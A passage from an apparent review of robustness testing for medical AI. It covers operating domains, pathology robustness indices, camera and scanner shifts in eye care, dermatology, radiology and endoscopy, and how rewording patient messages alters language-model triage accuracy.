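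In *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry*, Shujaat (2026) proposes a more detailed version, a "Clinical Operating Domain" that covers the setting, type of imaging, patients, procedure, contraindications and how far the clinician can reverse the result. An AI that looks for decay in children's X-rays would have different limits from one that plans implants for adults, partly because children move more and their teeth and jaws are still developing. Shujaat states that the framework has not been empirically validated.

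An operating domain defines where a system may be used, and a robustness specification lists what it has to withstand there. The MRI example mixes the two. "Scanners from the four leading makers" is a boundary, and the list doesn't specify whether the assistant should carry on, warn the radiologist or decline at a hospital that uses a fifth make.

*Automated Vehicle Traffic*, a 2026 review, reports that under driving standards, a vehicle meant to drive without a human ready to take over must be able to bring itself to a state of minimum risk when it leaves its domain. In effect, that manoeuvre has to work in a much wider domain than ordinary driving does. By the same logic, the MRI assistant wouldn't have to write good reports on scans from the fifth maker, but it would have to recognise those scans and decline to report on them. Testers would need some of the scans to check that it did.

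The chatbot can take actions as well as give advice. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* (2026) recommends that studies of such systems define in advance which data and tools the AI may use, when it must stop, and who can approve or interrupt its actions. The pharmacy list covers these points only in its item on prescribing limits.

### A proposal that nobody has yet put on trial

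Xian and colleagues published their proposal as a Comment and did not test it by writing a specification for a working product, running the tests and checking whether the results predicted performance in a clinic. A fair trial would compare tests drawn from a specification with an equal number of generic tests and see which better predicted the errors that clinicians later found. The nearest evidence is the chest X-ray study by Stammel and colleagues, which supports scanner-specific tests but not the whole method.

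*MedFM-Robust* (Cui, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides 40 perturbations, 28 of them specific to medicine, for eight types of medical imaging. When models answered questions about altered images, the performance of specialised medical models fell by less than 20%, compared with 54% for the general-purpose Gemini-2.5-flash, which Google has since superseded. The benchmark spans several tasks, so it is closer to a collection of ready-made tests than to a specification for one task. It also tested models that outline structures in images. Their performance degraded nearly twice as much after fine-tuning with LoRA, which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters, as after full fine-tuning. A hospital that fine-tunes a model should therefore repeat the robustness tests afterwards.

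*Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty*, a September 2026 review of AI in joint replacement, comes closer to a specification for one specialty. For each use of AI, it lists the main failure modes, their clinical consequences, a technical safeguard and an outcome to measure. Software that identifies an existing implant from an X-ray, for example, can fail on poor images, unfamiliar angles and implants absent from its training data. Misidentification can disrupt planning for a repeat operation, so the outcomes include correct identification and planning time. Listing the consequences is a useful addition to what Xian and colleagues proposed, because it explains why each item is included.

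### Shifts that nobody listed

A specification covers only what its writers thought of. Xian and colleagues argue that, for efficiency, a specification need only protect performance under commonly anticipated mechanisms. This claim seems too strong for tasks in which a rare failure could kill someone, and their own examples leave out ordinary problems. Neither example includes a comparison between patient groups, such as older and younger people, although the same article discusses group robustness at length. The pharmacy list also omits medical advice that has changed since the model's training, a problem that Zeng and colleagues found in the strongest language models as recently as October 2026.

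A deeper difficulty, as *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out, is that engineers mostly turn to machine learning when they cannot fully specify the conditions in which a system will operate. If they could list every condition, they might not need a model that learns from examples.

The available methods reduce the problem but don't remove it. Xian and colleagues want to link specifications to incident reports, so that a failure in use can become a new priority. Adversarial searches can find weaknesses that no clinician would have predicted. Software can also monitor incoming cases for signs that they fall outside the expected conditions, but only if someone has defined those conditions well enough. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) derives the conditions from recorded data instead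 of relying only on foresight. A hospital could do something similar with its past scans, but these would include no data from scanners it had not yet bought.

### Shifts that arrive together

In real cases, more than one condition usually changes at a time. For example, a restless patient may lie in an older scanner while a tired doctor types a hurried question. Xian and colleagues acknowledge that several mechanisms can affect a task at once, but their examples list the conditions separately.

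The number of combinations grows quickly. Four makes of scanner, three contrast settings, four levels of motion, five body regions and two ways of wording the request give 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 2 = 480 combinations. At 300 cases each, a full test would require 144,000 cases. Software testers often reduce the number by choosing a set in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. That would take about 20 combinations here, though it could miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions are combined.

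Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, objects that such shortcuts don't show how often a system will fail in use, because they ignore how often each combination occurs. In Wiesbrock's illustration, a classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%, and one who reverses the numbers measures 86%. Either tester could have calculated the accuracy for Germany, 90.7%, by weighting the results for cats and dogs by their proportions there.

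Wiesbrock has experts state how common each condition is and how the conditions depend on one another, then uses an algorithm to estimate the frequency of every combination. In a hospital, for example, motion may be more common in emergency scans, and those may come mostly from one machine. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automated trains, and a hospital would need good records to copy it. A representative sample would contain few of the rare combinations that worry clinicians most. If one scan in 1,000 combines severe motion with the oldest scanner, a random sample of 300 will probably include none. Evaluators can test extra cases of that kind, report the result separately, and weight it by its true frequency when they calculate the overall error rate.

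## Which changes in images matter in pathology, eye care, dermatology, radiology and endoscopy?

Any step between the patient and the screen that differs from one clinic to the next may degrade the performance of an AI that reads images, but whether it deserves a test depends on the decision at stake. In Tang's study, changing the camera had no effect on detecting diabetic retinopathy but nearly ruined the detection of haemorrhages, so a specification has to pair each change with a task. Some specialties have much better evidence for these pairings than others.

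### How a hospital leaves its mark on a tissue slide

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at tissue under a microscope. A technician cuts the tissue into very thin slices and colours them with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), dyes that turn cell nuclei purple and most other material pink. A scanner then photographs the slide, and software divides the picture into small patches for the AI to analyse. Slice thickness, dye strength and scanner make vary between laboratories, and these differences can change the image without changing whether the patient has cancer.

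In June 2026 BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, reported that the features foundation models extract from slides could identify the hospital a slide came from with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a model had learned to associate one hospital with healthy tissue, and it confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch from that hospital as normal.

### The robustness index, from ten neighbours

Researchers at BIFOLD and elsewhere built a benchmark called PathoROB to measure the problem. *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) used it to test 20 foundation models on images from 34 medical centres, covering 28 biological classes such as tumour and normal tissue.

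PathoROB's main measure, the robustness index, depends on what a patch has in common with its nearest neighbours, the patches that a model represents with the most similar numbers. In an invented example, a tumour patch comes from hospital A, and the tester examines its ten nearest neighbours.

| Neighbour | Number | Shares with the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour, hospital A | 5 | Tissue and hospital |
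| Tumour, another hospital | 2 | Tissue only |
| Normal tissue, hospital A | 3 | Hospital only |
| Normal tissue, another hospital | 0 | Neither |

The index leaves out the five neighbours that match on both tissue and hospital, because either match could explain why they are close. It also leaves out any that match on neither. Of the remaining five, two share only the tissue and three share only the hospital, so the index is 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.4.

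Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, label the two informative kinds SO (same biology, other hospital) and OS (other biology, same hospital). For a whole dataset, the tester adds up the counts for all patches before dividing:

*R* = ΣSO / (ΣSO + ΣOS)

If a second patch had six SO neighbours and two OS neighbours, the index for the pair would be (2 + 6) / (5 + 8), or about 0.62. A score of 1 means all the informative neighbours share the patch's tissue type, and 0 means they all share its hospital.

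Edwin de Jong and two colleagues proposed an earlier index in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They divided the number of neighbours with the same tissue type by the number from the same hospital. Neighbours that match on both are counted in both numbers, which pulls the result towards 1. The example above would score 7 / 8 = 0.875. With 40 more neighbours that matched on both, it would score 47 / 48 = 0.98, which looks almost balanced, while the newer index would still be 0.4. The older index balances at 1 and has no upper limit, whereas the newer one balances at 0.5 and can't exceed 1. A score of 0.9 is therefore poor on the older index and very good on the newer one, so anyone comparing published scores has to check which index was used.

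### What the index found, and how far to trust it

Kömen and colleagues found deficits in all 20 models. In *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*, Ebbert and Della Corte (2025) reported scores from 0.463 to 0.877, with models trained on more data tending to do better (correlation 0.692). BIFOLD adds that models trained on both images and text reports were among the best. Correcting the features after training substantially reduced the risk of hospital-driven errors but did not remove it.

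A model's average can hide a very low score on one dataset. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) report an average score of 0.469 for Phikon-v2 across three PathoROB datasets. The model scored 0.768 on the oesophageal cancer images but 0.019 on Camelyon, a collection of lymph-node images for detecting breast cancer that has spread. A score of 0.019 means that about 98 of every 100 informative neighbours matched an image's hospital but not its tissue type.

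The index also has its weakest support on Camelyon. Grisi and colleagues found that only 10–46% of the dataset's patches, depending on the model, contributed to the score. The index used each patch's 11 nearest neighbours, but the first informative neighbour was typically about the 149th nearest, so most patches had none to count. Two models' scores could therefore be based on largely different patches. The problem was much smaller on the other two datasets, where at least 67% of patches contributed.

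Grisi and colleagues propose CRoMa, which scores each patch by comparing its average distance to the five nearest SO patches with its average distance to the five nearest OS patches, however far away they are. On Camelyon, it ranked the models in nearly the same order as the robustness index (a correlation of 0.95), so the criticism hardly changes the ranking. CRoMa is more useful for showing how many patches are at risk within one model. Virchow2 and CONCH had the same median score, but the hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 13% of patches in Virchow2 and 23% in CONCH. Across the 20 models, this share ranged from 9% to 99%.

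Neither measure counts wrong diagnoses, but Grisi and colleagues found that models with higher median scores lost less accuracy when the training data encouraged a classifier to rely on the hospital of origin. De Jong's team looked at errors more directly, by examining the neighbours responsible when a simple classifier named the wrong cancer. By chance, a fifth of these neighbours should have come from the same hospital as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

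### Scanners, stains and a partial repair

Differences between hospitals can have a more specific cause, such as the scanner. The Camelyon slides come from five Dutch centres, three of which used the same scanner model. When Filiot and colleagues plotted Phikon-v2's features, slides from those three centres formed one cluster, while the two centres with other scanners each formed their own. For this model, at least, the scanner seems to have mattered more than other differences between the laboratories, although five centres are too few to be sure.

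Filiot and colleagues, who work at the pathology AI company Waiv, then fine-tuned ten foundation models to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average robustness index rose from 0.72 to 0.87, and every model improved. Phikon-v2 went from 0.019 to 0.702 on Camelyon, although the fine-tuning used no images from its five centres. Phikon, an older related model, reached only 0.244.

They report no trade-off with performance on other benchmarks, which include tumour grading and survival prediction. That holds on average, but some individual results worsened, such as H0-mini's ranking on one set of classification tasks. These benchmarks don't directly measure whether a diagnosis stays the same when a laboratory replaces its scanner, so a hospital would still have to check that itself.

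*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a 2026 study, directly tested seven models on soft-tissue tumours, a rare and varied group, in controlled staining and scanning experiments. Three of the models, UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN, were encouragingly robust, particularly when the training data included a few slides with varied staining. A model may therefore carry a strong hospital signature and still perform a particular task acceptably.

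Such experiments are more useful to a laboratory if they use amounts of variation that occur in practice, because generic colour changes may produce slides that no laboratory would make. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) select reference staining conditions and then simulate changes towards those measured targets. The tester can then attribute any drop in performance to a specific property of the stain.

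### Prostate grading on an unfamiliar slide

Pathologists use the Gleason system to grade prostate cancer by the arrangement of its glands. The boundary between patterns 3 and 4 matters most for treatment, because it can determine whether a patient is monitored or has surgery or radiotherapy. Pathologists often disagree about this boundary.

Ebbert and Della Corte built their benchmark around this decision. They chose nine slides from nine patients, each with plenty of benign tissue, pattern 3 and pattern 4, and cut them into 2,770 patches. They tested seven foundation models in two ways. In the easier test, a simple classifier learned from 80% of a slide's patches and graded the rest. In the harder one, it learned from eight slides and graded the ninth.

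The seven models' accuracy was 71.5–79.6% within a slide and 47.2–59.7% on an unfamiliar one. Four of them scored below 48% on unfamiliar slides, while a program that always answered "pattern 4" would average about 46% because that pattern is so common in the benchmark. The models were also less reliable at separating pattern 3 from pattern 4 than at separating benign tissue from cancer, and confusing the two patterns can lead to clinical harm.

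The robustness index did not predict these results. Virchow2, the only model that scored above 1 on de Jong's original index, tied for the lowest accuracy on unfamiliar slides. HistoEncoder, a model trained specifically on prostate tissue, had the highest accuracy even though its features most clearly revealed which slide a patch came from. A general robustness score is therefore a poor substitute for testing how well a model makes the decision itself.

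However, the benchmark has only nine slides, which is enough to expose a weakness but too few to choose a product. All nine came from one institution, Radboud, so the test covers differences between patients and slides but not between hospitals. The mix of patterns also varies widely, with pattern 4 making up 15% of one slide and 74% of another, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

### Eye care: ungradable images and cheaper cameras

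A fundus camera shines light through the pupil and records what the retina reflects. A small pupil admits less light and can leave parts of the picture in shadow. A cataract, a clouding of the lens, scatters the light and makes the picture hazy. The operator can also focus poorly or aim the camera slightly off target. The decision these problems put at risk is usually whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

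Bad photographs are common. *FunPiQ* (Wang, Morano and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of EyePACS, a large American collection, in which 42% of images had quality problems and 19% were unsuitable for diagnosis. But when two teams independently judged the quality of the same subset of EyePACS images, their labels differed for 11% of them.

The disagreement is partly about what the images are for. In another collection, images marked as bad were still good enough for glaucoma screening. Glaucoma damages the optic nerve, and its signs appear mainly at the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Haze at the edge of the picture may not matter for glaucoma if the disc is clear, but it could easily hide a haemorrhage. Wang and colleagues therefore had readers mark each region of 300 photographs as good, usable or bad. A specification could likewise state which parts of the retina must be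 visible for each task, and require the system to request another photograph when they are not.

*FunPiQ* tests software that judges image quality, and the people who graded its images put haze, shadow and severe blur into the same "bad" category. It therefore doesn't measure how cataracts or small pupils each affect disease detection. Ordinary care could supply good test cases for both. Many clinics use drops to widen the pupil, and photographs taken before and after the drops would show the same retina on the same day. Photographs taken before and after cataract surgery would make a similar pair if the retina hadn't changed in between.

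Cameras have received more attention. *FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well foundation models detect any diabetic retinopathy, cases that need referral and signs of glaucoma, using ten public datasets. On mBRSET, a dataset of photographs taken in Brazil with a phone-based camera, encoders trained on general images had an average AUROC of 0.754, compared with 0.592 for encoders trained specifically on eye images. This difference of 0.162 was the largest for any dataset.

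This suggests that training on conventional eye photographs may have made the specialised encoders too dependent on images from desktop cameras. Restrepo and colleagues caution that mBRSET also differs in its patients and labels, so the camera may not fully explain the result. They also evaluated the encoders on each dataset separately, so the result compares encoders on phone photographs but doesn't measure how much a finished product's performance would fall if a clinic switched from a desktop camera to a phone.

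Switching the task from diabetic retinopathy to glaucoma reduced performance as much as any change of camera. General image encoders' scores fell from 0.867 to 0.742, and those of medical language models that accept images, all versions of Google's MedGemma, fell from 0.868 to 0.656. Some of the drop is probably due to differences in how the datasets define glaucoma. Even so, a clinic shouldn't assume that a model with good retinopathy results is ready for glaucoma.

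Tang tested the switch between cameras directly, on 12 tasks. The five in this table show how uneven its effects were.

| Task | AUROC, Canon | AUROC, Nikon |
|---|---|---|
| Swelling of the central retina | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| Enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma | 0.871 | 0.850 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.976 | 0.909 |
| Retinal damage from high blood pressure | 0.864 | 0.690 |
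| Haemorrhage | 0.804 | 0.569 |

Using higher-resolution images did not solve the problem. When the classifier that Tang selected staged diabetic retinopathy on Nikon images, its agreement with specialists fell even more at the two highest resolutions than at the resolution chosen on Canon data. The Nikon camera is also much cheaper second-hand, so clinics with less money may get less reliable results.

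### Dermatology: phones, lighting and skin tone

Dermatology AI analyzes ordinary photographs, increasingly taken with phones, and images from a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that a clinician holds against the skin. Phone pictures vary in distance, focus, lighting and the processing that each phone applies. Dermatoscope images are more uniform, but hair, ink marks and gel still get into the frame. Both kinds of image are used to decide whether a spot can be left alone or needs a specialist or a biopsy.

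Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues (2025), in *DermAI*, trained several small image classifiers on a Brazilian collection of phone photographs and tested them on two other collections covering the same six diagnoses. Average accuracy was 74.6% on the original collection and 49.8% on phone photographs the team took at a public hospital in Brazil. On DDI, a deliberately diverse set of clinical photographs, it was 16.7%, the same as random guessing among six diagnoses.

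The collections differ in patients, skin tones and mix of diagnoses as well as cameras, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to phones alone. Removing poor-quality pictures from the training data hardly helped, as accuracy rose to 52.0% on the hospital's pictures but fell to 15.8% on DDI. Adding hospital pictures to the filtered training data raised accuracy on DDI to 57.0%, which suggests that a lack of variety in the original data was a bigger problem than blur.

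Skin tone is one of the most important things to test and one of the hardest to measure from a photograph. Clinicians often use the Fitzpatrick scale, whose six types describe how skin responds to sunlight as well as how dark it is. Since most image collections don't record it, researchers commonly estimate skin colour with the individual typology angle (ITA):

ITA = arctan((*L*\* − 50) / *b*\*) × 180 / π

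Here *L*\* is the skin's lightness in the image and *b*\* is its position on a scale from blue to yellow. A patch of skin with a lightness of 65 and a *b*\* of 15 has an angle of 45°, which falls in the usual "light" band. If a shadow lowers the lightness to 55 and changes nothing else, the angle drops to about 18° and the same skin is classed as "tan".

In *CAMEO*, Attia and Mukherjee (2026) tried to group dermatoscope images by skin tone, using ITA, to compare accuracy between groups. When they inspected the "dark" group, they found that many images were dark because of shadows, hair, lesion pigment or imaging artefacts, so a fairness result based on these groups might have reflected lighting rather than skin tone. They abandoned the comparison and reported that it had failed.

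The same problem can affect treatment. *Hair Segmentation and Skin Characterization on Macroscopic Dermatological Images for Laser Treatment* (2026) describes cameras built into the handpieces of hair-removal lasers, where automatic white balance and room lighting drastically alter the apparent skin tone. The proposed remedy is to exclude hair, shadows and moles from the measurement, then calibrate the colour against a spectrophotometer, an instrument that measures colour directly. A clinic testing AI across skin tones would do better still to have clinicians record skin type in person.

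Attia and Mukherjee assembled 100 images of darker-skinned patients from an international archive, half of them melanomas. Their baseline classifier, trained on images from Austria and Australia that mostly show light skin, was 84.8% accurate on images similar to its training data and 64.0% accurate on these. When they set aside 37 images that were statistically unlike the training data, accuracy on the other 63 was 81.0%.

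They treat the recovery as a sign that much of the drop came from unfamiliar images rather than from poor classification. For a clinic, the images they set aside are more worrying, because those patients would need a diagnosis too. Judging by the figures, the classifier was right on only about 13 of those 37 images. A filter like this would be valuable if it sent such cases to a dermatologist, but they should still count in the reported score. The darker-skinned patients also came from different clinics, so skin tone is again only one of several possible causes.

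Objects around the lesion can also mislead a model. Clinicians often place a ruler next to a spot that worries them, so a classifier can learn to associate rulers with melanoma. The dark ring a dermatoscope leaves at the edge of the image differs between devices and can reveal which clinic took the image. In 52% of the 3,000 training images that Attia and Mukherjee analysed, more than 40% of the evidence the classifier relied on lay near the image border. A useful test for dermatology would add or remove a ruler without changing the lesion.

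### Radiology: scanner makers, bedside X-rays and movement

An X-ray machine sends a beam through the body to a detector and finishes in a fraction of a second. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) builds images from radio signals over several minutes, and the operator chooses among many settings. The make of the machine, its age and the hospital's protocol all affect the image. AI errors can affect decisions ranging from how quickly a radiologist looks at an urgent scan to how a doctor treats a failing heart.

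A model's performance can differ greatly between scanner makers or hardly at all. Stammel and colleagues' pneumonia classifiers did markedly worse on X-rays from Philips machines. In Kelly and colleagues' mammography study, performance differed between two machines from the same maker. *Automated identification of MRI series using a hierarchical modular machine-learning pipeline* found almost no difference between makers on a much simpler task, naming the type of MRI series. Accuracy was 85.7% for General Electric, 84.4% for Philips and 85.5% for Siemens. It was 77.3% for Toshiba, but with only 22 examples, that result is compatible with anything from 59% to 91%. Magnet strength made no difference either. These results don't show that a model would find tumours equally well on all four makes.

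For brain tumours, *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found no usable robustness results in 213 studies and recommends, among other things, tests with missing sequences. An MRI examination normally includes several sequences, each highlighting different tissue, and a patient who can't lie still any longer may leave before the last one.

Radiology tests could also compare chest X-rays from portable and fixed machines. Patients who can stand usually go to a fixed machine, where the beam enters through the back. Staff take a portable machine to patients who are too ill to move, and the beam usually enters through the chest, which makes the heart look larger. These patients may also be slumped, with tubes and wires across the image. A model could mistake the magnified heart for an enlarged one, or treat signs of a portable X-ray as evidence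 of disease because the sickest patients in its training data had them.

The better test cases would come from patients who had both kinds of X-ray within a few hours. A simple comparison of accuracy on the two kinds would not isolate the effect of the machine, because the patients differ as much as the machines do.

The nearest local test is older and doesn't make that comparison. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, 2022) describes 410 chest X-rays gathered at a community hospital group in Ontario to evaluate AI before using it. The set included 250 random images, 40 that radiologists' reports described as poor quality, and others chosen because they were unusual, urgent or otherwise difficult. The AI's sensitivity, the share of abnormal X-rays it caught, was 20.7 percentage points below the developer's figure, and the gap was 43.4 points for critical findings. But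 the commercial software tested was designed for X-rays with the beam entering through the back, so the results are weak evidence about its performance on bedside images.

The evidence on movement is firmer, at least for the heart. *Extreme Cardiac MRI Analysis under Respiratory Motion* (2025) reports the results of a competition to outline the heart on scans affected by breathing. The organisers scored the outlines with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas, so 100% is a perfect match. The winning algorithm's score for the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, was just over three percentage points lower on the worst images than on the best.

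The same algorithm's average error in the volume of the full ventricle more than doubled between images with mild and severe motion, even though a three-point change in the Dice score sounds tolerable. Doctors use that volume to calculate the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the ventricle pumps out with each beat. If a ventricle holds 150 ml when full and 88 ml after a beat, the ejection fraction is 41%. If the AI measures the full volume as 140 ml, the fraction becomes 37%. Heart failure treatment often differs above and below 40%, so this 10 ml error could change the patient's diagnosis and drugs. A specification for this task should therefore limit the error in volume or ejection fraction and treat the Dice score as secondary.

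### Endoscopy: reflections, bubbles and an unclean bowel

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to find and remove polyps, growths that can turn into cancer. AI marks suspected polyps on the live video. The bowel wall is wet and the light sits next to the lens, so bright reflections are constant. The camera moves, instruments pass in front of it, and bubbles or leftover stool can cover the wall if the patient's bowel preparation was poor. Any of these could affect whether the doctor notices a polyp and removes it.

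*DepthPolyp* (2026) measured the combined effect of several of these conditions by training five models to outline polyps in clean, well-lit images and testing them on images with motion blur, poor focus and reflections. Their Dice scores fell by between 15.5% and 22.4%. Training on degraded images recovered much of the loss. Some of the degradations were artificial and others came from real video in a separate dataset, so the drop may partly reflect different patients and equipment. The conditions were also scored together, so an endoscopy unit can't use the result to judge whether reflections or blur matter more.

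*TRUE-Colon* (2026) gives some idea of which conditions are hardest for polyp detectors. It compared four detectors of different designs on frames from full-length procedures. All four handled clearly visible polyps but failed on certain frames with reflections, motion blur, an instrument in the way or a flat polyp. Because they failed on the same frames, buying a different design would probably not solve the problem. These frames are selected examples, so they don't show how often each condition causes a miss.

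Counting bad frames can also exaggerate the danger. Colonoscopy video runs at dozens of frames a second, and a reflection that hides a polyp in one frame may be gone in the next. The patient needs the AI to mark the polyp, at some point, for long enough that the doctor can see it. Missing a flat polyp in every frame is much more serious than detecting a prominent one intermittently. A specification should therefore measure performance per polyp rather than per frame.

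Evidence on bowel preparation is thinner. *RRTS Dataset* (2025), a collection of colonoscopy images from a low-resource setting, reports that preparation and lighting varied, which made it harder for staff to label polyps consistently. Poor preparation can therefore make the reference labels unreliable as well as making polyps harder for the AI to detect. But the dataset's description doesn't measure how much a detector's performance drops as preparation worsens, and neither of the other two endoscopy studies isolates the effect of bubbles. Doctors already routinely score preparation after a colonoscopy, so hospitals could report how well the AI detects polyps at each score without creating artificial images.

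### The five specialties compared

| Specialty | Leading shifts | Decision at risk | Best evidence | Where it is thin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathology | Scanner, stain, differences between slides | Cancer diagnosis; monitoring or treating prostate cancer | Deficits in all 20 models across 34 centres; prostate grading at 47–60% accuracy on unfamiliar slides | Prostate test has nine slides from one institution; few direct tests of diagnosis after a scanner change |
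| Eye care | Camera, framing, ungradable images | Referral to a specialist | Haemorrhage AUROC down from 0.804 to 0.569 between cameras, with retinopathy detection unchanged | Thin for small pupils and cataract haze; camera and image quality hard to separate |
| Dermatology | Phone, lighting, skin tone, rulers and hair | Biopsy or reassurance | Accuracy down from 74.6% to 49.8% and 16.7% on other collections | Skin tone, camera and clinic change together; only 100 images in the darker-skin test |
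| Radiology | Scanner maker and age, movement, bedside X-rays | Urgency of review; treatment based on heart measurements | Error in heart volume more than doubled with severe motion | Very thin for portable versus fixed X-ray and for brain tumours |
| Endoscopy | Reflections, blur, instruments, bubbles, bowel preparation | Finding and removing a polyp | Dice scores down by 15.5–22.4% on degraded images | Very thin for bubbles and bowel preparation; effects of single conditions not separated |

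## Which changes in wording matter when AI advises patients or clinicians?

A hospital can record which scanner produced an image, but it has no similar label for how a patient writes. People can describe the same illness to a language model in a worried paragraph, a vague sentence or a line of medical shorthand. The table shows six common kinds of variation, using an invented patient. He is a 62-year-old man who needs an ambulance because he has had crushing chest pain for half an hour, spreading to his left arm.

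| Variation | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Lay language | "It's like someone's sitting on my chest" | Call an ambulance |
| Anxiety or hedging | "It's probably nothing and I hate to bother anyone, but..." | Call an ambulance |
| Irrelevant detail | He also describes his holiday plans | Call an ambulance |
| Style of note | A nurse writes "62M c/o CP 30 min, rad L arm" | Call an ambulance |
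| False belief | "It can't be my heart, my cholesterol is normal" | Call an ambulance, and correct the belief |
| Missing fact | He mentions only "a bit of chest discomfort" | Ask how long it has lasted and whether it spreads, and say when to call an ambulance |

The model's advice should stay the same however a patient describes his pain, however nervous he is and whatever unrelated details he mentions. If he states a false belief, the model should also correct it. Missing facts are harder to test because the best reply may be a question, which a tester can't grade against the answer to the complete description.

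### The same patients in different words

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with practising physicians on triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care and what kind. The study used 1,954 cases from several sources, including posts on a Reddit forum where clinicians answer health questions, messages attached to summaries of cancer patients, and exam-style cases. GPT-4o rewrote the cases in up to four ways: one version swapped the patient's gender, one removed it, a "colourful" one added words such as "really" and "very", and an "uncertain" one added hedges such as "maybe" and "I think". Only the forum posts and cancer messages got the colourful and uncertain versions, because only they contained a patient's own words. With the originals, this made 6,232 scenarios.

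Models and physicians answered yes or no to three questions: whether the patient could manage at home, whether they should come in to be seen, and whether they needed a test, referral or other medical resource. Ten physicians, with an average of 12 years' experience, made 7,356 annotations on 2,454 of the scenarios, nearly always with three physicians per scenario. No physician read two versions of the same case, and the majority answer on the original version counted as correct for every version.

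| | Accuracy on original wording | Average change after rewriting, where physicians' majority answer stayed the same (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | −13.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 89.7% | −3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 78.1% | −14.2 |
| MedGemma-27B | 74.2% | −1.3 |

GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original wording, but its accuracy fell by 10.11 percentage points under the colourful tone. Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.91 points. Averaged over the three decisions, GPT-4o scored 79.9% on the colourful messages, compared with about 90% on the originals from the same two sources. The 91.7% figure is not the baseline for this drop because it includes exam-style cases that nobody rewrote in a new tone.

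The physicians also did worse on the colourful messages, scoring about 84% compared with 89% on the originals, so colourful language lowered GPT-4o's score by about twice as much as theirs. The physicians' true drop may be even smaller, because their score on the originals was inflated. Each physician's answer to an original case counted towards the majority that defined the correct answer, whereas different physicians read the rewritten version.

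Some of the loss may also be reasonable. A patient whose pain is "very" bad may need more care than one whose pain is bad, so adding the word can change the correct label. Some rewrites also sound unnatural. One of the examples GPT-4o was given to imitate was "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze?"

For this reason, Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer was the same for both versions. This removed between 9% and 27% of the cases, depending on the change. The last column of the table gives the results, averaged over all four kinds of rewriting. GPT-4o's loss of 3.6 points is therefore not directly comparable with the 10.11, which was for colourful tone alone. When the message sounded uncertain, GPT-4o's accuracy in deciding whether a patient should be seen still dropped from 96.0% to 86.6%. The physicians' consistency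 in this analysis means little, because the cases were selected for it. The team also acknowledges that two messages may differ clinically even when physicians give the same yes or no to both.

Changing or removing the patient's gender, whether or not that is a realistic test, lowered GPT-4o's score by an average of 3.4 points and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 15.0. Physicians lost at most 2.4 points on any of the three decisions. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added a race and sex to the start of 150 exam questions, and six models changed 20.3% of their answers. But their software also made the patient 45 years old whenever the opening gave no age, even in a case about a newborn. Some of the changed answers may therefore have been sensible responses to a different patient.

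### Too much care or too little

Gourabathina and colleagues also separated two kinds of error. The harm rate covers care wrongly withheld or recommended, and the overburden rate covers unnecessary escalation, such as an extra test. Physicians had low rates of both on all three decisions. Most models had higher overburden rates than the physicians, and rewriting often raised those rates further.

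The models erred in different ways. When deciding whether patients could manage at home, Qwen2.5-32B had a lower rate of overburden than several other models but a much higher rate of harm after some of the rewrites. DeepSeek-R1-32B often had high rates of both when deciding on visits and tests.

Small hedges in a patient's message can push a model's advice toward more care or less. In one message, a person with stomach pain, diarrhoea and constipation blames a spicy lunch. The physicians saw no need for a test or referral in either the original or a version where the writer sounds less sure. All five models matched the physicians on the original, but recommended a test or referral for the uncertain version. In another message, a patient has had pain and difficulty when swallowing for a week and asks whether it is a side effect of treatment. The uncertain version says "some" difficulty and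 asks whether it is "likely" a side effect. The physicians wanted this patient seen and tested in both versions, but four of the five models stopped recommending either when the message was uncertain. In a cancer clinic, failing to recommend a needed visit and test is a far more serious mistake than recommending an unnecessary stool test.

The source of the message also mattered. Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy fell by 19.6 points on the cancer messages and 14.4 on the forum posts when the tone was colourful. MedGemma-27B became more accurate on the cancer messages after a change of tone. A clinic can't assume that a model's results on general health questions will hold for its own patients.

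The answer format of a test may also cause errors. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) examined how multiple-choice questions affect versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen. Internal features linked to medical content changed less between formats than comparable features chosen at random. The models may therefore process the same medical facts in each format and make errors later, when they select an answer. Robustness tests for a chatbot that will reply in free text should also use free text.

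### An earlier dataset, and summaries that changed human decisions

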